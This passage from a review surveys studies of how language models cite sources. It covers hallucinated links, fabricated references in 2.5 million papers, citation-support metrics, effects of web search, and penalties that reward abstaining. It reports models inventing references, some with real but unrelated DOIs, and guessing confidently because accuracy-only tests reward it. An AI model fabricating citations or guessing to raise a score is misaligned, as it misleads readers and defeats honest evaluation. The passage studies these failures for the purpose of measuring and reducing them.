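Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but this doesn't follow from their definition. If a real page goes offline and the archive never copied it, they count it as invented, which pushes the rate up. This could happen to the council's notice about the new gates, since few people link to a small town's website. Other errors push the rate down, such as counting an invented address as real because it forwards to a working page. Without knowing how large these errors are, we can't tell whether the true rate is above or below the reported figure.

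The size of the problem depends on how many dead pages the archive missed. Suppose, for illustration, that it lacks copies of 30% of the real pages that have since gone offline. Real but dead pages would then account for 9.4% of the links from OpenAI's agent (6.6% ÷ 0.7), rather than the 6.6% classified as stale. The other 2.8% would have been wrongly classified as hallucinated, so the rate of invented links would fall from 3.5% to about 0.7%. The same correction would lower the rate for Gemini's agent only from 13.3% to 11.1%.

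The correction changes nothing for the four OpenAI search models, because none of their roughly 110 failed links were stale: the archive had no copy of any of them. If many of these links had once led to real pages, the archive should have had copies of some. Rao and colleagues are therefore probably right that the models made the links up, unless something in the links' format kept the archive from finding copies.

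A separate difficulty is that many publishers' websites block automated visitors, returning the code HTTP 403. In the ExpertQA set, this happened with 6.6% to 17.0% of each model's links. Rao and colleagues did not count these links as failures. They later opened a sample of 383 in a real browser and report that 99.7% were not dead. However, even in the browser, 83.8% of the sample led to a paywall or some other barrier. A barrier shows that the website is running, but a publisher's site might show the same one for an address that never existed.

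The researchers' free checking tool, urlhealth, classifies blocked pages, connection failures and most other error codes as "unknown". About a fifth of the distinct links in the ExpertQA set fell into this class. In a sample of 600, 89% led to live or blocked pages and 11% were dead. Among the connection failures, 52% led to sites that were running. The main study had counted connection failures as non-resolving, so some of its failed links were probably live.

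How a study counts links that it cannot check automatically can affect the results more than the differences between models do. GPT-5.1's search results included 15,273 links to the discussion site Reddit, which limits how many pages a program can request. Rao and colleagues opened some by hand, found that they worked, and counted all 15,273 as live. Counting them all as failures would have raised GPT-5.1's non-resolving rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

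### When models check their own links

Rao and colleagues also let the three newer models use urlhealth while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions, so the models could replace bad links before finishing. They report that the share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This description is too generous to GPT-5.1. Its 0.6% covers only dead links with an archived copy, and urlhealth marked another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, for a total of 2.4%. The equivalent totals are 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. A further 10% to 20% of links remained unknown. The models had also used urlhealth to correct their links before it scored them, so the final rates cover only errors it can detect. A link to a working but irrelevant page would pass both the correction and the scoring.

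The tool alone was not enough. In an earlier trial, GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the checks but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. At the end, 7.5% of its links were not live, and 48 hallucinated links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

### Invented references in 111 million

Tests of chatbots show what models produce, but not how much of it people pass on. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers posted or published from January 2020 to August 2025. Some of the papers came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), which host preprints, papers that authors post without waiting for a journal. The rest were a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical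 journal articles.

The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and left out the 18.2% of references that had no title. To avoid counting a real reference as invented because of a typing error, their program accepted a title that differed from a record by up to three characters, or by a small share of its length. It also accepted a title that lacked its subtitle. The search matched 95.1% of the remaining references.

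The remainder included many real works. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, removed entries that did not point to academic works, such as news articles, and re-extracted titles from references that software had split in the wrong place. That left 1.54% unmatched. Zhao and colleagues then searched Google Scholar, which covers more works than the databases. They accepted a work with its own record there, a citation-only entry with at least three citations, or a title that appeared in at least three records. They did not accept a single mention, because Google Scholar can list an invented work after one paper has cited it.

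Some real works still slipped through, as they had before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The researchers therefore did not label any individual reference as invented. Instead they estimated how far the unmatched rate had risen since that month, with an adjustment for changes in which journals authors cited, and calculated

invented references in a month = references in that month × rise in the unmatched rate

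In August 2025, the rise for arXiv was 0.39 percentage points, or 3,353 invented references out of roughly 860,000. It was 0.21 points for bioRxiv, 0.27 for PubMed Central and 1.91 for SSRN. Because the data end in August, the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December to estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Subtracting the old rate removes errors that stay constant, but not errors that grow. If authors began to cite more papers too recent to be in the databases, those real papers would be counted as invented. But the method also misses any reference that combines a real title with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a likely underestimate. They also found more unmatched references in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields. The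 correlation makes language models a plausible cause of much of the rise, but it can't show where any one reference came from.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found the same trend but far fewer cases in a second audit, published in *The Lancet*. The share of papers citing a non-existent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in about three years of open-access papers in PubMed Central, according to Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

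Differences in method explain at least part of the gap. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed ID (the number of an article in the main index of medical research), which left out more than a fifth of the total. They also confirmed suspicious cases individually, while Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical excess that may include real works. Both audits are evidence that invented references have become much more common, but the actual number remains very uncertain.

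### False alarms

Matching a reference to a database can be difficult because one work can have several correct records. A physicist may post a preprint in 2021, present it at a conference in 2022 and publish it in a journal in 2023 under a slightly different title. A reference to the preprint is correct, but a program that checks it against only the journal version will mark the year, the venue and perhaps the title as wrong.

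*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) dealt with this by collecting the citable versions of each paper in its test. Of 997 papers, 13.4% had both a published version and an arXiv preprint. The share was 44.8% in quantum computing but only 0.4% in medicine, so a checker that ignores versions will raise more false alarms in some fields than in others. The 2.0% share in artificial intelligence looks too low for a field where preprints are common. OpenAlex, the database used in the study, may often fail to link the versions.

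Other testers loosen the rules instead. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test for reference checkers, allows for normal differences in year between a preprint and its final version. Abu Ahmad and colleagues ignore year, venue and authors, and accept a reference if its title is at least 90% similar to one in Crossref, a database of DOI records. Their rule prevents most false alarms caused by differences between versions, but it also accepts a reference that has a real title and invented authors.

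A preprint of January 2026 wrongly reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to a source. Its author withdrew the figure in November. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, rechecked the same papers and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations that the original program had classed as phantoms was fabricated. The program had read the references from PDF files, where spaces often disappear, so it treated a DOI and the web address printed after it as one identifier, which did not work. It also mistook fragments of tables for references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

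For the new audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and kept "not found" separate from "not checked", so that a failed search no longer counted against a reference. He reviewed the doubtful cases by hand. Manual review also made a large difference in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research. The researchers could confirm only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented, though their strict criteria probably missed some.

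Automatic tools are not yet accurate enough to replace this work. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references, of which 71 were sound and 33 had faults. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references. RefChecker caught the most faulty references, 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 sound ones. If it performed equally well on 10,000 references with İlter's fabrication rate, it would catch nearly all of the roughly 14 fabrications but also flag about 5,000 sound references. Fewer than one flag in 350 would then be for a fabricated reference.

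### A working link to the wrong paper

An invented reference can also pass a check that only tests whether its DOI works. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 references it gave for reviews of mental health research. It attached a DOI to 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

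Comparing the title behind the identifier with the title in the reference would catch most such cases. This check is less reliable for what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One of his examples cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with its correct arXiv identifier but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. The working identifier makes the false reference look more credible. Nine of the 13 fabrications İlter reports were chimeric, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of them.

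*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a test built on unsolved questions in biomedicine, provides the clearest evidence that a working link proves little. Three models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) searched scientific databases and cited 4,863 identifiers, of which only about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times as high because the program treated identifiers as nonexistent when a database was temporarily refusing requests.

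A judge model then checked the titles and abstracts of 4,649 of the cited works and classified 15.9% as not supporting the claim attached to them. A second judge's figure was 10.6%. In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective and cited a real PubMed ID, but the ID belonged to a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. The 91% figure was roughly right, and the model's answer named the correct trial.

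Jeong calls all of these "wrong-paper" citations, but the label covers two faults. The vaccine citation is a reference failure because the identifier does not belong to the trial that the model named. It would have been a content failure if the identifier had led to the right trial but the trial had reported a different result. The 15.9% includes both faults, so it isn't the share of links that lead to the wrong work. To separate them, a tester must compare the linked record with the title or author given in the answer, which is impossible when the answer gives only an identifier.

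## Does the cited source say what it is cited for?

After finding the right source, a tester still has to compare it with the claim. Studies that make this comparison report failure rates from below 3% to above 80%. The studies test different systems and use different rules for matching citations to sentences and deciding what counts as support. These rules can affect a score about as much as the system being tested.

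### Citation recall and citation precision

A tester can check whether a sentence's citations support it, and whether each citation contributes to that support. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines a score for each check in a test called ALCE, where a model answers questions from a collection of 100-word passages and may cite up to three per sentence. A natural language inference model then checks whether the cited passages entail the sentences.

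Citation recall is calculated from a score for each sentence in an answer. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages together entail it, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average of these scores.

Citation precision starts from the citation. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

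- The passage does not entail the sentence by itself.
- The sentence's other citations still entail it without that passage.

The precision of an answer is the average over its citations.

Suppose an answer about Carrow Sands includes the sentence "The barrier opened in 1987 and got new gates in 2015." It cites the council's leaflet, the council's notice about the gates and an article about dredging. The leaflet gives the first date and the notice gives the second, so the three texts together entail the sentence, and its recall is 1. Neither the leaflet nor the notice entails the whole sentence alone, but removing either one would leave part of the sentence unsupported, so both citations count. The dredging article is irrelevant because it adds no support, so precision is 2/3.

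Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations, because people often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice. If two sources each back the whole sentence, both citations score 1.

ALCE's rule penalizes partial support much more heavily. If the sentence also gave the cost of the gates, and none of the sources mentioned it, recall and the precision of all three citations would fall to 0, although two of the citations would still support most of the sentence. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) compares ALCE's scores with those from its own version of the measures. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, recall was similar under both, at 23.7% and 26.1%, but precision was 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under the paper's.

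In 2023, Gao and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About half of the answers lacked full support from the passages they cited. In another experiment, ChatGPT answered factual questions from memory, and a program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. The answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts as when ChatGPT had read the passages first (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall was much lower (26.7% against 73.6%). Much of what ChatGPT wrote from memory may have been true, but the citations did little to help a reader check it.

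A model can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it finds and citing it. ALCE therefore scores correctness and fluency separately.

### Two tables for each answer

ALCE supplies the passages, while commercial systems find their own pages on the web. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, checks such systems by filling in two tables for each answer, both with a row for every statement and a column for every source the answer lists. The first table records which sources each statement cites, which a program can read off the text. The second records which sources support each statement, whether or not the answer cites them there. A judge model fills in the second table by comparing every statement with every source, which took about 80,000 comparisons in the study.

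Here is an invented answer about Carrow Sands, with one table laid over the other:

| Statement | Leaflet | Tebbutt's report | Council's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The barrier opened in 1987 | cited, supports | supports | cited |
| 2. It may have reduced damage in the harbour district | – | cited, supports | – |
| 3. The council replaced the gates in 2015 | cited | – | supports |
| 4. Flood damage in the town has halved | – | cited | – |

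The answer makes five citations, and the sources offer four instances of support. Two cells have both. The scores are

citation accuracy = cells with both / cells with a citation = 2/5 = 40%

citation thoroughness = cells with both / cells with support = 2/4 = 50%

DeepTRACE counts a statement as unsupported only if none of the listed sources supports it. Statement 4 is the only such statement here, so the rate of unsupported statements is 25%. Statement 3 counts as supported because the notice supports it, even though it cites the leaflet, which has nothing about the gates.

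Citing more sources easily raises thoroughness. If the answer cited all three sources for all four statements, its thoroughness would be 100%, but its accuracy would fall to 4/12, or 33%. Low thoroughness isn't necessarily a fault, since one good source is often enough.

The researchers collected 303 questions. Of these, 168 are leading questions on disputed subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The results describe the systems as they were on 27 August 2025. The paper counts nine systems, but its tables list 11 configurations:

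| Configuration | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com, deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| You.com, search | 68.3% | 24.4% | 30.8% |
| Bing, search | 65.8% | 20.5% | 23.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
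| Perplexity, search | 49.0% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.5, search | 39.8% | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| You.com, ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5, search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

Most configurations had a citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. You.com's ARI agent listed an average of 199 sources per answer. It had the highest thoroughness but one of the lowest accuracies, as one would expect from a system that cites freely.

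The figures for unsupported statements are harder to trust. Perplexity's research agent wrote about 30 statements per answer with about six citations, of which 58% were accurate. Each answer therefore had three or four accurate citations, and each of those requires a statement that the source supports. But if 97.5% of statements were unsupported, there would be fewer than one supported statement per answer. The 97.5% covers only statements relevant to the question, so the accurate citations could in theory belong to irrelevant statements, but the judge's instructions describe sentences with citations as almost always relevant. Copilot's figures have the same problem.

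In three of the seven columns for the newer configurations, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%, although the definitions don't link the two. One of these two rows may therefore contain an error.

The paper also does not explain how it counts partial support. Its judge can rate support as "full", "partial" or "none", but the support table allows only yes or no. If most failures are partial, counting them as yes or as no could greatly change both accuracy and the share of unsupported statements.

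### What does search repair?

Search should help a model more with references than with content, because it can copy references from a real page. HALLUHARD (Fan and colleagues, February 2026) tested models with and without search.

HALLUHARD has 950 starting questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the judging has four steps:

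1. A model extracts claims that come with a reference, and the testers draw up to five at random from each answer.
2. Another model plans web searches for evidence, in up to five rounds. In each round it can open about two web pages and one PDF.
3. Software selects the passages closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source backs the claim. If it can't decide, the system passes the claim to a model that can browse the web.

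To limit cost, the researchers used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of these three fields, which still gave up to 1,500 claims per field. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead checks them for packages and functions that do not exist, and an answer fails if it contains any.

The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% over the four fields, compared with 60.0% without search. For GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, the rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with search. These averages combine the share of claims that were hallucinated in three fields with the share of answers that contained hallucinations in the fourth, programming. When programming is excluded, the rate fell with search from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2.

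For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference and content failures separately:

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed more than three quarters of GPT-5.2's reference failures but less than a third of its content failures. With search, 52.6% of its claims had a reference failure, a content failure or both, only a percentage point more than the share with a content failure. A tester who checked only whether the references were correct would therefore have missed nearly all the faulty claims.

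Opus 4.5 improved far more on content. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models' choice of sources explains this. GPT more often finds research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models cannot open from a search result. Claude cites more encyclopaedic pages, which it can read. If so, some of Claude's lead comes from choosing sources that are easier to read, though a researcher might have preferred the original paper.

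Outside programming, the rates also rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The researchers think models build on their own earlier mistakes, which a test with one question per conversation cannot detect. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

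### Does more searching lead to worse citations?

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found that more searching made citations worse. The researchers, from the consulting firm PwC, used 14 models as deep research agents and tested each citation in three ways. The first test, Link Works, checks whether the page opens. In the second, Relevant Content, a judge model decides whether the page is on the same topic as the claim. In the third, Fact Check, a judge model decides whether the page supports the specific facts.

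Twelve of the 14 models had working links more than 94% of the time. The scores for factual support were much lower and varied far more:

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
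| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The paper describes 130 research questions, but the success rates suggest that the models answered fewer. Pixtral Large, for example, produced a report with valid citations for 16.7% of the questions, which matches 5 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. Every other success rate also fits 30 questions. If each model answered only 30, small differences between models mean little, and Pixtral Large's score for factual support (51.4%) is based on about five reports.

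For the experiment on search depth, the researchers took two models and varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning the number of times the agent could run a search or use another tool. The table gives the share of citations that passed Fact Check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
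| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points and Opus 4.6 by 22. The paper's "42%" is the average of these two falls, in percentage points. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes models worse at tracking which facts came from which source.

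The starting point of this decline is uncertain. The paper does not give the number of citations at each depth, and an agent limited to two tool calls probably cites very little. The percentages in the first row could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 (11 supported) and 5 for Opus 4.6 (4 supported). Between 10 and 100 calls, GPT-5.4 fell by only 9 points and Opus 4.6 by 16. The decline is probably real, but it may be much smaller than the difference between the first and last rows.

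Several scoring rules could also lower the results, and some may do so more as reports get longer:

- A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the preceding sentences in the passage that have no citation of their own. If a paragraph ends with one citation, the source has to back every sentence in it.
- The judge sees one source at a time. If a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, each page backs only part of it.
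- A citation fails if the facts are absent from the page or if the judge is uncertain, just as it does if the page contradicts them.

An agent that has read 50 pages may write more sentences that combine several sources than an agent that has read two, and its score can then fall even if it makes no more errors. Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving the judge all of a sentence's sources together, as ALCE does, and counting contradictions separately from missing facts.

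The researchers may also have given the judge too little of each page. For Relevant Content, they cut the source to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They do not mention a cut for Fact Check, but if they made the same cut there, the judge would have failed any claim whose evidence came later on the page.

### When journalists check the sources

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used journalists rather than a judge model to check answers. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. One criterion was whether the source that the assistant provided supported the claims in the answer, and the journalists could report no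 issues, some issues or significant issues.

Significant sourcing issues affected 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so the average without Gemini was about 18%. Significant issues of any kind, including factual errors and missing context, affected 45% of answers.

The 31% includes answers that give no source, so it is not the rate at which cited sources fail to support the claim. Missing sources were a large part of Gemini's problem, as 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54% of its answers, evaluators also found claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to verify. For example, it would write "according to CBC News" and then link to other organisations or to nothing. The EBU's companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists 14 kinds of sourcing failure, and only one of them is a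 source that does not contain or support the claim.

The test itself may have caused some of Gemini's false attributions. The broadcasters began their questions with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without finding a page from it.

But the journalists also found errors of content, some of them subtle. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". A judge model that only looked for matching words might well miss this error. In a more serious case, Perplexity found no report by a Georgian broadcaster about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, and presented the lack of a report as the broadcaster's view that there had been no salute.

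The BBC had run a smaller study about six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of the assistants' answers to the BBC's questions that had a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The comparison is rough because the questions changed and the first round used paid versions of some of the assistants. Gemini's rate of sourcing issues in the BBC's sample stayed at about 47%, compared with 72% across all the broadcasters, so the result also depends on the language, the broadcaster or the people doing the rating. The German broadcaster DW reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

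Public broadcasters have a stake in these results because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and the study includes a call for regulators to act. Their journalists are also especially well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresents their reporting.

### Why do the rates differ so much?

Differences in the rules would produce different scores even if every study tested the same answers. Consider two pieces of text. The first is a paragraph of four sentences with one citation at the end, and the source supports only the last sentence. The second is the sentence about the barrier's opening and its new gates, with citations to the leaflet and the notice, which support it only together. If partial support does not count, the scores are:

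| Measure | Paragraph with one citation | Sentence that needs two sources |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall (ALCE) | 25% | 100% |
| Citation precision (ALCE) | 100% | 100% |
| Citation accuracy (DeepTRACE) | 100% | 0% |
| Fact Check (Onweller and colleagues) | 25% | 0% |

The paragraph's fault is that three sentences lack a citation. ALCE's two measures show this through low recall and high precision. Fact Check scores the same three sentences as if each had a false citation. The second text has no fault, yet two of the measures give it the lowest possible score.

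The standard of support matters at least as much. In *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 14 models on 222 medical questions, using four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They gave every model the same relevant guideline sections and told it to back each claim with a word-for-word quote. Software checked whether the quotes were accurate, and a judge model then decided whether they supported the claims fully, partly or not at all.

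Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quote to 98.0% of its 658 claims. The quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims but at least partly supported 97.7%. In one example, the model wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote recommends discussing low-dose aspirin for this purpose but does not mention the 12th week, so the claim would pass only if the tester accepted partial support.

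The missing details often appeared elsewhere in the sections the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge model search those sections for further evidence, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The failure rate for the same claims is therefore about 63% if the quote must fully support the claim, 15% if full support can come from anywhere in the sections, and 2% if partial support is enough. A clinician who wants to verify an answer without opening the guideline needs the first figure. The second is more relevant to someone worried that the model made things up.

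GPT-5.4's quotes fully supported 75.6% of its claims. Opus 5 scored lower, partly because it wrote more long sentences, and longer claims are harder to support in full. But it also scored lower among claims of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models to quote evidence for every point in a sentence, most of them improved, though a gap remained.

Some of the variation comes from the questions. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs from the guidelines, so the evidence was almost always available, and they describe the setting as close to the best case. Half of HALLUHARD's research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and a model will find much less about those. The EBU's rates also differ because the EBU counts answers rather than claims. A journalist may find no significant issue in an answer with ten good citations and one poor one, but counting by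 claim would give a failure rate of 9%.

Even the ranking of the models can change from one test to another. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's citations were supported, compared with 48% of GPT-5.4's. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6%, among the best results, while Haiku 4.5 scored only 24.9%. Much of Haiku's low score was due to missing or inaccurate quotes. Only 56.5% of its claims had an accurate quote attached, so more than 40% failed before the judge considered whether the evidence supported them. Onweller and colleagues did not ask for quotes, so this weakness could not affect Haiku's score in their test.

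## Does the model answer when it should decline?

Tests of claims and citations check the answers a model gives, but sometimes the model should not have answered. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot without a search tool how long the Carrow Sands barrier is, and the chatbot has no reliable information. It can abstain by replying "I don't know", or it can give a figure that sounds right. Giving the figure is overconfident, even if the guess is correct. A tester can look for this overconfidence by asking many questions and counting how often the model declines and how often it answers wrongly.

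### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess can gain a point and cannot lose one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article on the company's website, shows the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, the collection of short factual questions:

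| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind the article, that this kind of scoring helps hallucinations persist. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and their argument has two parts.

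The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contain no errors. This assumes that the pretrained model's probabilities are well calibrated. Hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished product, because a developer can later train the model to say "I don't know".

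The second part explains why later training has not solved the problem. Developers compare their models on well-known tests, where a model that guesses will beat an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, and nine of them marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. The researchers therefore doubt that more hallucination tests will help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

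### When does an answer pay?

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The tester picks a threshold t, at least 0 and below 1. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering pays if this is greater than zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

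p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering pays only if p is greater than t. Here is what the rule implies for an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

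(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The same algebra applies to a whole test. A model's total score is above zero only if more than a fraction t of its attempted answers are right. If the total is negative, the model would have done better by declining every question.

Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty, and that testers should build it into the tests developers already care about. A model that is told the penalty can do well at every level by guessing when wrong answers lose no points and declining when they lose many. Without that information, a model that often declines will score higher under some penalties and one that usually guesses will score higher under others, so the test can't show which is better.

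### What happened when models saw the rule?

The same team tested the proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They first tried a simple way to reduce errors without stating any rule, in which the model answered each question twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed.

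| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Score with a penalty of 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The method lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's penalised score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

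The researchers then added the rule to the questions, in an equivalent form that gives credit for abstaining. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised the models' scores by 0.03 to 0.20. Comparing answers now improved the results at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero means less, because abstaining has no benefit there and the researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two answers.

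Stating the rule can also show when a model's lead in accuracy comes from guessing. In a new run without the rule, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, at 20.6% to 16.0%. When the instructions were to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

The four leading models usually abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero. At a threshold of 0.75 (a penalty of 3), this means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

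Smaller models barely responded to the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one experiment with 500 factual questions, Moon stated the rule with and without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions that the models declined:

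| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost none. Without the line, the higher threshold made the models slightly more likely to answer. For one version, the decisions on 40% of the questions were inconsistent, such as declining at one threshold but answering at a stricter one. A model that followed the rule would do this only if reading a different threshold changed its estimate of how likely it was to be correct.

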